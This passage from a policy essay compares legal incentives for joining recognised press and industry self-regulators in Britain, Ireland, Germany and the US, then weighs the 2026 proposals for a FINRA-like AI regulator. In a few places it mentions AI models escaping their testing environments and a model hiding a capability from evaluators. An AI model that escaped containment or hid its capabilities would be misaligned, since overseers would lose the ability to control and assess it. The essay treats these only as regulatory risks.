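It is easier to see why the incentive failed by writing down when a single firm would gain from membership. Ignoring any sense of duty, it joins when

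q(Lout − Lin) + G > F + K

Here q is the chance that the legal incentive takes effect. If it does, the firm's expected legal costs are Lout outside the scheme and Lin inside it. G is the gain in reputation from joining, F is the membership fee, and K is the disadvantage of losing control, such as having to print an apology that the editor thinks undeserved.

Suppose, for illustration, that membership would save a publisher £400,000 a year in expected legal costs, that G is worth £20,000, and that F and K total £150,000. The publisher then gains by joining if 400,000q + 20,000 is greater than 150,000, so q must exceed 32.5 per cent. At a 60 per cent chance it gains £110,000, and at a 10 per cent chance it loses £90,000.

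The officials' estimate provides a rough check on the £400,000 figure. Dividing their totals by 126 cases gives about £95,000 to £317,000 per case, so saving £400,000 would take roughly one to four such cases a year. A large tabloid might face that many, but a village newspaper would not, and if a publisher's legal saving is near zero, no value of q would make it large enough to matter. Anderson claimed that some of Impress's early members were micro-businesses and blogs to which the cost rules would not have applied. If she was right, those members joined for reputation or out of conviction.

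For publishers at the other extreme, K is very large. With the same legal saving and reputational gain, a publisher that puts F and K above £420,000 stays out even if the incentive is certain. Someone who believes, as Black does, that the scheme threatens press freedom may put K far above that.

The condition also leaves out the advantage of waiting. Section 40 depended on whether the publisher was a member when the claim began, so a publisher could have stayed outside until ministers acted and then joined before the next claim. Membership costs a net £130,000 a year in the example, so publishers had little reason to join early. The real threshold was therefore probably higher than 32.5 per cent for any publisher that could join quickly. An incentive for AI developers could remove most of this advantage by protecting a developer only over models it released while it was a member.

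The value of q also depends on what firms do. If all the large publishers stay out, a minister who commences the penalty imposes it on almost the entire national press, shortly before needing that press to report on an election. Each refusal to join makes commencement less likely, which gives the next firm more reason to refuse. The High Court refused to let large publishers remove the incentives by staying out of Impress, but they got the main one removed by campaigning against it.

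Publishers could point to IPSO as a regulator of their own, so joining Impress added less to their reputation than it would have if the alternative had been no regulator. IPSO's existence also gave ministers a reason to delay section 40 and then to repeal it.

One British incentive did take effect, so q is 1 in this case. Since November 2015, members have been protected from exemplary damages. No large publisher has joined to get this protection, which the Panel attributes to publishers settling nearly all claims before a judge can award such damages. The protection therefore saves them little. Publishers can also put strong pressure on claimants to settle, because a claimant who refuses an offer and then wins less than that at trial generally has to pay the publisher's costs from the refusal onward. Hugh Grant said he accepted a settlement from News Group Newspapers in 2024 because a trial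 could have cost him around £10 million even if he proved every allegation.

### What could replace section 40

In September 2025 the Press Recognition Panel issued a public call for information that asked, among other things, what encourages publishers to join, reform or create a recognised regulator, and what discourages them. The Canary's *Inaccurate, misleading and intrusive press reporting is causing serious harm* (2026) reports that more than 35 people and organisations responded. The respondents it names are mostly charities and campaign groups, such as Amnesty International UK and the Runnymede Trust. They are better placed to describe the harm that bad reporting does than to explain why a national newspaper refuses to join.

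In its *10th Annual Report on the Recognition System* (2026), the Press Recognition Panel drew on the responses and asked for new incentives. It also cited polling in which 54 per cent of the public wanted a regulator independent of both government and the industry, and 3 per cent wanted one run by the industry. These figures do not show that G is large, because people can prefer an independent regulator without changing which newspaper they buy.

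In June 2026 the Press Recognition Panel made a more specific proposal in its reply to a government Green Paper (a consultation document) on the future of the media. The government was considering whether to make social media platforms display trustworthy news more prominently, and asked how to define a trustworthy provider. The Panel proposed that only members of recognised regulators should receive this prominence or the legal privileges that news publishers have under laws such as the Online Safety Act.

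Prominence might be a better incentive than section 40 because publishers would benefit from it every day, not only when somebody sues. However, its value depends on who else gets it. The Panel worried that the government might accept compliance with the Editors' Code as sufficient proof of trustworthiness. IPSO's members would then qualify without leaving IPSO and would gain nothing extra by joining Impress.

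The politics may not be any easier. Petley's *Why the British Press Are Really Angry About the Government’s Planned Media ‘Prominence’ Law* reports that the *Telegraph* has already attacked the Green Paper as a plan to manipulate what adults read. Lisa Nandy, the Culture Secretary, criticised IPSO's record in March 2026 but said the government would "tread carefully and cautiously" on press regulation. Taylor's *Nandy says UK Government is ‘not neutral’ amid press regulation call* reports that she told MPs in September that the government was "not neutral" about protecting citizens, without committing to a new incentive. A publisher estimating q today would probably still choose a low number.

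### Ireland

Ireland is the closest comparison with Britain. Its publishers set up a Press Council and a Press Ombudsman in 2007, and the Defamation Act 2009 allowed the justice minister to recognise the Council if it met minimum requirements. The minister recognised it in 2010, with the approval of both houses of parliament.

Membership gives publishers a modest legal advantage. Section 26 of the Act, as passed, gives publishers a defence of fair and reasonable publication on a matter of public interest. A court deciding whether the defence succeeds may consider how far a member followed the Council's code and rulings. But a non-member can ask the court to consider whether it followed equivalent standards, so publishers can still use the defence without joining.

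In Ireland, a minister grants recognition and can revoke it, which puts the Irish press scheme closer to the government than the British one. Ireland's national newspapers still joined, including the Irish editions of the *Sun*, the *Mirror* and the *Daily Mail*, whose sister papers refused recognition in Britain. This weakens the view that British publishers stayed out purely on principle.

Two other causes probably matter more than the defence. The first is the threat of legislation. In 2006 the Irish government published a privacy bill alongside its defamation reforms, and the press had good reason to show that it could regulate itself before the bill went any further. The joining condition does not capture this threat well, because a privacy law would have applied to members and non-members alike, so a single publisher could have stayed out and relied on the others to prevent the law.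 This free riding was less of a problem because the industry was small enough to act together.

The second is that members gave up little control. The Irish Council cannot fine a newspaper, and its main sanction is to make the newspaper print the ruling against it. Owners, publishers and journalists hold six of its thirteen seats. The newspapers had decided to join long before the Irish government published a bill to reform the Defamation Act in 2024, so a later change to the defence cannot explain their choice.

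### Germany

The German scheme aims to protect children from harmful television and online content. Under a treaty between the German states, in force since April 2003, a commission of experts and officials certifies private self-regulators. One of these, the FSF, covers commercial television, and its members include the main broadcasting groups. Another, the FSM, covers online services and has members such as Google and Deutsche Telekom.

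Members benefit because the public regulator defers to the scheme. If a broadcaster submits a programme to the FSF before transmission and follows its decision, the commission can act against the broadcaster only if the FSF exceeded the legal limits of its discretion, not merely because the commission would have decided differently. For online services, the commission must generally refer a suspected breach by a member to the self-regulator first. The treaty makes an exception for the most serious illegal content, such as Nazi propaganda.

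This advantage is valuable because the law applies to everyone. A German broadcaster that does not join the FSF must still obey the youth-protection rules, and it answers directly to a public authority that can fine it. A British newspaper that does not join Impress answers to IPSO, to its own complaints department, or only to the courts. In the joining condition, German law makes Lout high and q equal to 1, and the alternative to a private regulator is a public one that may be harder to satisfy. A small online service can also join to avoid needing its own youth-protection officer, because the self-regulator can take on that officer's duties.

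Deference cannot explain why the self-regulators exist, because broadcasters founded the FSF in 1993 and internet companies founded the FSM in 1997, years before the treaty. But deference may explain why firms kept paying for them and sent them difficult cases. American AI developers already have legal duties under laws such as SB 53, and a legislature could attach the same kind of deference to those duties. The European Union gives signatories of its AI code a looser benefit, an accepted way to show that they comply with the law.

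### The United States

Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) approves private "safe harbour" programmes for websites and apps that collect information from children under 13. Each programme must protect children at least as much as the FTC's own rule does and review its members at least once a year. A website or app operator that complies with an approved programme's guidelines counts as complying with the rule. If an operator falls short, the FTC considers its record in the programme before deciding whether to act.

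On paper this is a stronger advantage than Ireland's, and it has been available for 25 years. About half a dozen programmes now operate, and their members include some well-known games and toy companies. But many children's services have not joined. For most of the scheme's history the public could not measure its coverage, because programmes did not have to publish their membership until the FTC changed the rule in 2025.

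The most likely reason for the limited take-up is that enforcement is rare. The FTC brings at most a few cases a year under this law, which covers many thousands of services. Suppose, for illustration, that a case would cost an operator $1 million and the chance of one is one in a thousand each year. The expected cost of staying out is then only $1,000 a year, less than any serious programme would charge to review a member. Even generous legal protection can therefore be worth little to a firm. A company that has already had trouble with the regulator will put the chance of a case much higher.

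A safe harbour can also attract firms that want light oversight. Operators choose their programme and pay it, so a strict programme may lose business to a lenient one. TRUSTe, which ran one of the approved programmes, settled with the FTC in 2014 over claims that it had skipped more than 1,000 annual reviews across its certification business. Aristotle's programme left the scheme in 2021 after the FTC raised doubts about its monitoring. High membership would therefore not prove that an incentive had improved firms' conduct.

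### Which incentives worked

| Scheme | Legal advantage for members | What a firm faces outside | Who joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, press | Protection from exemplary damages; the costs rule never took effect | IPSO, its own complaints process, or only the courts | More than 120 mostly small publishers; no national newspaper |
| Ireland, press | A court may count compliance with the code towards one defence | The same defence, if it met equivalent standards | The national newspapers |
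| Germany, youth protection | The public regulator defers to the self-regulator within legal limits | Direct regulation, including fines | Major commercial broadcasters and large online companies |
| United States, children's privacy | Following approved guidelines counts as compliance | Direct but infrequent enforcement | A minority of services |

German deference is the legal incentive most likely to have worked. Firms can see exactly what they gain from membership, and they face a working public regulator if they leave. The American safe harbour has a similar design but a weaker result, which suggests that the incentive depends on how likely the public regulator is to act. Ireland reached high membership with only a minor legal benefit, so the threat of a privacy law and the light demands on members were probably the main reasons firms joined. Section 40 is the hardest to judge. It might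 well have persuaded some large publishers if ministers had commenced it in 2016, but nobody can tell how many would have joined and how many would have refused and paid the costs.

Other differences between the schemes could account for much of this, and four schemes are too few to separate their effects. German broadcasters had run their own self-regulator for a decade before they gained any legal benefit from it, and an industry used to outside judgement gives up less by accepting certification. Youth-protection decisions are usually about when a film may be shown, while a press regulator may order a newspaper to admit in print that its story was wrong. Britain's publishers had just been through a hostile public inquiry, and some faced years of litigation over phone hacking, which may have made any concession look dangerous.

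British and Irish newspapers come closest to a controlled comparison, because some of the same companies decided whether to join a recognised regulator in both countries. In Ireland they joined one that was recognised by a minister, could not impose fines and had industry members on its board, but in Britain they refused one that had better protection from ministers, substantial fines and a board that barred serving editors. These companies seem to have objected more to losing control to an independent regulator than to the government's part in recognising it.

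## How would a federally supervised self-regulator for AI work?

Most of the American proposals of 2026 would require a developer to join a private regulator, or pass its tests, before offering a frontier model in the United States. A government agency would oversee the regulator. The proposals usually model it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers.

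### How FINRA regulates brokers

FINRA is a nonprofit corporation registered in Delaware and supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A firm that trades securities for customers must register with the SEC and, in almost all cases, join FINRA. Until 1983, a broker could stay out of FINRA's predecessor and answer directly to the SEC. Congress ended that option, partly because direct supervision strained the agency. Expulsion from FINRA would now put most member firms out of business.

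Members pay for the regulator through fees. Thomas puts FINRA's budget at $1.3 billion, nearly as much as the SEC's. SEC rules require a majority of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry, and the board currently has 12 public governors and 10 from industry.

FINRA drafts its own rules on matters such as record-keeping, fraud and the supervision of employees. A substantial new rule needs the SEC's approval after a period of public comment, which often takes a few months. A minor change takes effect immediately, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. Federal law also lets the SEC "abrogate, add to, and delete from" FINRA's rules without waiting for a proposal, though it rarely does so.

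FINRA's examiners inspect firms' records and question their staff. If they find a breach, FINRA can settle with the firm or file a complaint. A panel of one hearing officer and two people from the industry normally decides the case. The panel can impose a fine, order repayment to customers, suspend a broker or expel a firm. The loser can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court. On appeal the SEC can cancel or reduce a penalty but cannot increase it. If the SEC thinks FINRA was too lenient, it has to bring its own case.

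### FINRA's record

FINRA's predecessor owned the Nasdaq market and was supposed to police its dealers. In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, found that the dealers almost never quoted many leading shares in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at customers' expense. In 1996 the SEC censured FINRA's predecessor, which agreed to spend $100 million on better enforcement. The SEC also made self-regulators reserve board seats for the public.

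Bernard Madoff ran an enormous fraud from a brokerage that FINRA and its predecessor supervised. FINRA set up a whistleblower office in response. The SEC had also missed the fraud, despite repeated warnings from an outside analyst, so the second layer of supervision did not protect investors from it.

*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) collects more recent complaints about FINRA. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large firms find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than proper compliance. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it applied the label to none, though SLCG Economic Consulting thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG sells advice to securities litigators and was working from public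 records, but it is still surprising that FINRA did not use a power it had wanted at all that year.

FINRA's defenders reply that the alternatives are worse. According to Thomas, the SEC has compared self-regulation with other designs several times and concluded that the expertise, flexibility and low cost of self-regulation outweigh the risk of capture. The SEC has an interest in that conclusion, since it would otherwise have to examine thousands of firms itself. Thomas also argues that a new law could fix some known faults, such as by stopping the regulator from spending the fines it collects. He adds that a fraudster could not hide among a dozen AI developers as Madoff hid among thousands of brokers. He is probably right about that, but the odd-eighths affair is more worrying for AI because it depended on competitors keeping to a shared habit, which is easier in a small group.

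### A supervisor that cannot write the rules

The American electricity grid has a different arrangement. In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and in 2005 Congress made reliability standards compulsory. A private body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), writes the standards for the companies that own, run or use the high-voltage grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) supervises NERC.

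FERC can approve a standard, send it back, or order NERC to propose one on a particular subject, but it cannot write one itself. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) describes this as a weakness because FERC cannot penalise an inadequate proposal.

FERC's orders have produced standards at different speeds. After gunmen damaged a California substation in 2013, FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a standard on physical security. NERC delivered it on time, and FERC approved it within the year. A standard on solar storms took much longer. FERC ordered work on it in May 2013 but did not approve the main part until September 2016, and it asked for changes when it did. An order with a deadline can evidently produce a standard quickly, but if the industry drags out work on a difficult subject, FERC can only keep sending the work back.

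NERC can fine companies, but a fine cannot take effect until 31 days after NERC notifies FERC, which can review it. FERC can also penalise companies directly, so its weakness is in writing rules, not enforcing them.

### The proposals of 2026

Thomas made the case for an AI version of FINRA in April and worked out the details in July. Between the two articles, Google proposed a frontier AI regulatory organisation (FARO) in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026). Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, announced the plan on 25 June in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*.

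On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, published a personal proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which calls for a "Standards Body" to test frontier models before release. Three days later Bloomberg, relying on anonymous officials, reported that Treasury secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan inside the administration (carried in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026).

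| Proposal | Members | Board | Funding | Supervisor | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, April | Developers above a mix of computing, revenue and research-spending thresholds | One seat per company, plus independent directors | Fees from developers | A new agency | Fines, suspension of a model, a ban on operating |
| Thomas, July | Developers of any model trained with at least 10^26 operations | Elected industry governors and a small independent majority | A levy on computing providers | A new agency within the Commerce Department | Extra tests or monitoring from the self-regulator; large fines and suspensions from the agency |
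| Google, June | Developers of frontier models, on the same threshold until a capability test replaces it | Independent and industry directors, in unstated proportions | Industry | Commerce, Treasury or Energy, among others | Not specified |
| Hassabis, July | Developers whose models reach set benchmark scores | An independent majority, with industry, government and open-source representatives | Mostly industry | Federal, but no agency named | None at first; later, no US release for a model that fails |
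| Bessent plan, July | Not reported | Not reported | Unclear | SEC | Not reported |

Oversight under the two Google proposals would be lighter at first than the comparison with FINRA suggests. Under the FARO, outside auditors would initially check each year only whether a developer had followed its own published safety framework, and audits against common standards would come later. Until then, a company could weaken its framework and still pass the audit, which is the problem with company codes that a self-regulator is supposed to fix. Google would also let developers fix problems before the auditors finalise their report, and the final report would go to the FARO in confidence.

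Two of the precedents Google lists are also imperfect models for a self-regulator. Google puts the American Medical Association beside FINRA and NERC, but doctors do not have to join the association, and state boards license them. It also includes the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, but the SEC appoints that board's members, which gives the industry much less influence over it.

Hassabis would begin with voluntary testing up to 30 days before a model's release. That is enough time for automated tests but short for laboratory trials with human subjects, which Anthropic has already found too slow. He wants the body to update the automated tests about every quarter. Once the tests proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

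Hassabis did not say who would decide when to make the tests compulsory. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, told Kahn that he understood the practical reasons for starting with a voluntary scheme but wanted a clear and precise plan for ending it. Developers might never agree that the tests were reliable enough, since agreeing would give the body power to stop their products.

### What became of the White House plan

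The administration had a recent reason to want a standing regulator. In June it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Anthropic then negotiated for two and a half weeks with no established procedure. OpenAI agreed to release its next model initially only to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis told Axios he wanted the new body running before the end of the year.

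The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that officials had circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for the makers of state-of-the-art models, but that the order had stalled. Hess (2026), in *US still pinning down AI approach*, also reported on 28 August that progress had stopped.

*Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, published by Hindustan Times in September, reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk had spoken to President Trump about their concerns with one plan for an industry-funded regulator, and had stalled it. In July, Musk had called Hassabis's proposal "a thoughtful framework overall". Evidently, a company's leader can approve of the general idea and still oppose a particular body with power over the company's models.

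The White House chose voluntary measures instead. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes a programme under a June executive order for sharing new models with the government up to 30 days before release. On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page accord on safety policies, audits and outside evaluation. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) also describes an interagency "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced on 4 October. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities in 120 days, around the start of February 2027. None of these measures creates a self-regulator, and the draft order appears to have gone no further.

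Even if the president had signed the order, it could not have created an AI version of FINRA. The president can set up a voluntary programme and decide how the government spends its money, but only Congress can require every frontier developer to follow a private body's rules. The SEC could not simply add AI models to FINRA's work either, because its existing authority over self-regulators concerns the securities markets.

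### Thomas's design

Thomas's July article has the fullest account of what such a law would contain.

The self-regulator would cover anyone maintaining a model trained with at least 10^26 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). Reaching that threshold would take about 29 days with 100,000 chips that each performed 400 trillion useful operations a second. Thomas says only a handful of current models pass it. He admits that it measures the scale of training, not what a model can do. A developer may also need less computing power if it trains its model partly on the answers of a better one, as some people suspect the Chinese company Moonshot did with its Kimi K3 model.

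Thomas would therefore let the supervising agency change the threshold and eventually replace it with a test of capability. The agency could also designate individual companies that had structured their business to avoid the rules. He would not leave these decisions to the self-regulator because its existing members would want a threshold that suited them. They could benefit from a low threshold that burdens small rivals or a high one that exempts their own cheaper models.

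The board would have two or three more independent governors than industry governors. The members would elect the industry governors, although each founding company might need its own seat during a transition. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Thomas relies on these terms to protect the regulator from politics, now that the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will.

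A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose each new governor, who would then need the approval of a majority of the industry governors and a separate majority of the independent ones. The agency could veto anyone they approved. No governors would be in place to approve the first independent members, so Congress would have to name them in the law or create a special committee to choose them.

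Thomas wants independent governors whom the industry respects, but his appointment rule gives the industry a veto over the people meant to restrain it. On a board with eight independent governors and six from industry, a candidate would need four of the six industry votes, so three industry governors could block anyone. If they blocked replacements for two departing independents, the sides would be equal, and a third unfilled independent seat would give the industry a majority. The British press charter avoids this by requiring the board to accept the appointment panel's nominees. Thomas could keep his rule and reduce the danger by letting independent governors stay in office until their successors arrive.

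**Rules and deadlines.** Technical staff would draft the rules, with help from experts lent by the companies. Thomas expects that a self-regulator left alone would write only the minimum that the law required. He would therefore give the agency both FERC's power to request a rule and the SEC's power to write one. The agency could ask for a rule on a given subject by a legal deadline and impose its own if the reply was inadequate. It would have to take public comments on its requests and give reasons for its decisions, and a court could review any dispute.

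Thomas's two articles differ on how quickly new rules could take effect. In April he wanted updates to tests to take effect immediately, with the agency able to suspend them afterwards, as happens with FINRA's minor rules. By July he thought the agency had to approve every new rule first, for constitutional reasons. If he was right in July, the self-regulator loses some of the speed that was the main argument for having it. Developers would also have good reason to challenge treating a change to a benchmark score as minor, because a new score can decide whether a company may release a product.

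**Examinations and penalties.** Enforcement staff, separate from the people who design the tests, would audit how developers choose data, train models and monitor them after release. Models for a company's own use would also have to pass safety evaluations. The self-regulator would resolve most problems through settlements, extra testing or closer monitoring, and leave major fines and suspensions to the agency. A developer could appeal to the self-regulator's board, then to the agency, and then to a federal court.

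Thomas thinks members would want the rules enforced because each would gain when a rival had to comply. But a developer that pushes for strict treatment of a competitor may face the same treatment next time. The agency's power to act first, or to punish the self-regulator for neglecting its duty, is a more dependable safeguard.

**Money and staff.** Thomas estimates that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year each, so a staff of 200 would cost $200 million a year before the body bought any computing time. He would raise the money from companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. NERC already does something similar, dividing its costs among areas according to how much electricity each uses. The law would set a minimum and a maximum rate as a share of spending on computing. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, for example, $200 billion of spending would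 raise $200 million.

The levy would make the body less dependent on fees from a few developers and raise money from foreign models running on American machines. It would have to cover a company's use of its own data centres as well as rented ones. Otherwise a developer such as Google, which owns much of the computing power it uses, could pay far less than a competitor that rents.

**Foreign models.** Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but would have no vote. Cloud companies could not offer a foreign closed model until the self-regulator had certified it. The agency would test models whose weights anyone can download, at public expense, and keep a register of those that passed. A business deploying one of these models would have to declare that it had not weakened the safeguards. Thomas accepts that a determined individual could still get round these rules.

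He rejects the SEC as supervisor because it lacks the expertise and secure facilities to test models for biological or cyber threats. He would build the new agency from part of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the Commerce Department. That choice was already open to doubt when he made it. Kahn reports that CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had already replaced its first pick for the post because he had once worked for Anthropic.

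Congress could instead create an ordinary regulator. Amodei has called for an agency like the one that oversees aviation, with power to block unsafe models. Thomas concedes that Congress could give such an agency industry funding, quick procedures and freedom to pay high salaries, but says it has never given a direct regulator all three. Some agencies have some of these features. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is funded by fees from them and sets its own pay scale. But its salaries are far below $1 million, and pay is probably the strongest practical argument for a private body.

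### Why a private regulator needs an agency above it

The private nondelegation doctrine in American constitutional law limits how far Congress can give public power to private organisations. A private body may help to regulate, but it may bind unwilling people only if a public authority keeps the final say.

Two Supreme Court cases about coal show how federal supervision can make self-regulation constitutional. A 1935 law let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal, together with representatives of more than half the miners, set maximum working hours for the whole industry. The Court struck it down in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), partly because it gave some producers power over their competitors. Under a 1937 law, boards of producers proposed minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld that law in *Sunshine Anthracite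 Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards worked under the commission. Supervised self-regulators still rely on that decision.

Courts disagree about how much control the agency must have. Horse racing became the main test after Congress created a private authority in 2020, supervised by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), to write and enforce national rules on doping and track safety. The FTC could approve or reject the authority's rules but could not rewrite them. In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this was too little control. Within weeks Congress gave the FTC power to change the rules. Another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, upheld the amended law in 2023.

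In 2024 the Fifth Circuit accepted the new rule-making powers but objected that the authority could investigate people and impose penalties before the FTC had any real control over the case. The Eighth Circuit disagreed a few months later. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside all three surviving appeal rulings and told the lower courts to reconsider them, without settling the question. It had just upheld a telephone subsidy in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, where a private company estimates how much money the scheme needs but a federal commission decides what telephone companies pay. That decision supports using private experts as advisers, but it gives less support to a private body that conducts its own investigations and punishes people.

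FINRA has faced a similar challenge from Alpine Securities, a brokerage that it tried to expel through a fast procedure. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that FINRA could not expel it before the SEC had reviewed the case. The ruling was preliminary, and the court let FINRA continue its proceedings. Joseph Hoefer reports in *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that FINRA then changed its rules and that in April 2026 a district court rejected Alpine's wider challenge to FINRA's constitutionality. FINRA has survived so far, but the district court's decision does not bind other courts.

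An AI law modelled on NERC would be at greater legal risk than one modelled on FINRA because FERC cannot rewrite NERC's standards, a gap like the one the Fifth Circuit found in the original racing law. A careful Congress would give the AI agency power to change the self-regulator's rules and require it to review severe penalties before they took effect.

The second precaution is awkward to apply to AI. A broker can keep trading while the SEC reviews its expulsion. If a developer can likewise release its model during the review, the model may cause harm before the review is finished. If it cannot, a private body has in effect kept a product off the market before any official has looked at the case. Congress would have to decide whether developers can release models during review by default, and set a short deadline for the agency.

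In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, Morgan (2026) raises an objection that a stronger supervisor would not resolve. Morgan is a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which supports free markets and has filed a brief against FINRA in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. He argues that anyone who exercises real executive power must be appointed under the Constitution's Appointments Clause. The president appoints senior officers with the Senate's consent, and Congress can let the president, the courts or heads of departments appoint junior ones. FINRA's examiners, prosecutors and rule-writers are not appointed in either of these ways.

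If the courts accepted this argument, FINRA itself would have to change fundamentally, which is one reason to doubt that they will. The risk to Thomas's plan is still serious because he wants the board to choose its own members to keep politicians from choosing them. Giving those appointments to the president would satisfy Morgan but remove much of the independence Thomas wants.

A body that relies only on contracts largely avoids these problems. AI developers could sign an agreement that lets a private standards authority inspect them, fine them and publish its findings, provided that antitrust law allowed competitors to make such an agreement. The authority's power would come from its members' consent, and a court could enforce the agreement like any other contract. Because Congress would have delegated no power to the authority, no federal agency would need to supervise it.

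The drawback is that a developer can refuse to sign, or leave when its contract allows. If the government then makes membership a condition of selling any frontier model, membership is no longer truly voluntary and the constitutional question returns. Thomas proposes a middle course while Congress considers a law. The president would sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which can protect companies from antitrust claims, and federal departments would buy only from developers that met the body's standards. CAISI would approve those standards, so a public authority would already have the final say over any rule used in federal purchasing.

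### Whether one body should do everything

An analysis from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the legal remedy of federal supervision defeats the purpose of self-regulation. A weakly supervised private body exercises public power without enough accountability, but strong supervision brings the approvals and delays that Congress was trying to avoid.

The history of securities regulation partly supports the argument. In the 1930s William O. Douglas, then chairman of the SEC, wanted the exchanges to lead while the government kept a shotgun "behind the door". By 1975 Congress had seen enough failures to give the SEC wider powers over exchange rules and discipline, and the agency also learned to influence self-regulators informally. Cato calls this the federalisation of self-regulation, and accepts that some of it was justified. But FINRA still writes most of its own rules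 and examines thousands of firms, so it has not simply become part of the SEC.

Cato proposes instead that several specialised private bodies test models, each supervised by an agency that already knows the subject. One for cyber risks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. The private bodies could set standards, run tests and issue provisional certificates. A government agency would either make any decision to impose a penalty or keep a model off the market, or promptly review the private body's decision before it took effect. CAISI would define which models counted as frontier models and set a minimum standard for all the evaluators.

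Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, also want to divide the work, but by function and source of money. They compare evaluators funded by developers to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which earned their fees from the companies whose debt they rated. They argue that only neutral money should pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean, while the industry could fund shared testing equipment. Thomas's levy would probably not count as neutral, because large AI developers and their suppliers would provide much of the money. Nguyen and colleagues would need another source, and public money would bring back the dependence on Congress that Thomas wanted to avoid.

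They also identify a problem that FINRA has never had, which is that a list of ways to break into a bank's systems, or to make a model help with a biological weapon, is itself a national security secret. The body would hold such findings about every major developer and have early access to the models, making it one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. It could become an intelligence agency without the usual legal controls if it worked too closely with the existing ones, but if it kept too far away, dangerous capabilities might go unexamined until an adversary found them.

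Nguyen and colleagues doubt that the tests are good enough to support firm decisions. Models quickly reach the top scores on benchmarks, evaluators often report results without properly stating their uncertainty, and a certificate can become outdated when a developer changes the system. FINRA's examiners can usually check whether a broker kept a required record, but an AI examiner may have to judge whether a model that passed every test is hiding a capability. Dividing the labour would not solve this problem, although competing evaluators might reveal where their methods disagree.

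Cato's plan is also difficult because frontier models are general-purpose, so most would need approval in several domains at once. Some dangers also do not fall clearly under any existing agency. Cato opens its argument with models that escaped from their testing environments, which is only partly a cybersecurity matter. The self-regulator would also need to know why the model escaped and whether its developer could still control it, and no federal agency yet has long experience of judging either.

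## Can verifiers be recognised instead of a self-regulator?

A public authority could certify several private assessors instead of recognising a self-regulator. Each developer would choose and pay one of them to check whether its safety measures were good enough. Britain's annual roadworthiness test for cars works in a similar but simpler way. The government authorises private garages to carry it out, and a car's owner can go to any of them.

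The Press Recognition Panel judges whether Impress is fit to enforce a code on its members, while an authority that certifies verifiers mainly has to decide whether each one is competent and free of ties to the companies it assesses. A verifier has clients instead of members, and it doesn't hear complaints from the public or fine anyone. Its main sanction is to withhold its approval, and a developer that dislikes its verifier can try another.

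Verifiers may not share a single developer code either. The garages all apply the government's test, but some AI proposals would let each verifier write its own standards, so two developers could hold certificates that meant different things.

### Regulatory markets and Ball's proposal

The idea comes largely from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who call it a regulatory market. In their scheme, the government decides what results it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Companies must buy regulation from a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one and switch later. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to push regulators towards cheaper and better methods, including AI tools for checking other AI systems.

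In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball names Hadfield and Clark's paper as one of his largest sources of inspiration. He was then a fellow at Fathom, an organisation that promotes this approach. Unlike Hadfield and Clark, he would let developers decide whether to take part.

Under Ball's plan, a legislature creates a commission of officials from technical agencies and outside experts, whom the president and Congress appoint (or a governor and state legislature, if a state adopts the plan). The commission licenses private bodies that have technical and legal credibility and can show they are independent of the industry. It can investigate them and revoke their licences, but it has no broad power to make rules about AI. Each private body publishes its own safety and security standards and audits its clients against them once a year.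 Ball would have the audits cover the whole company, because developers update their models almost weekly and a certificate for one model would soon be out of date.

In return, a certified developer gets protection from tort claims, which injured people bring to seek compensation, when others misuse its model. If a criminal used the model to defraud a thousand people, the victims could not sue the developer. They could still sue if the model had escaped from the developer's own testing environment and defrauded them without any user's help. A developer that behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence would lose the protection, and laws on matters such as consumer protection and civil rights would still apply.

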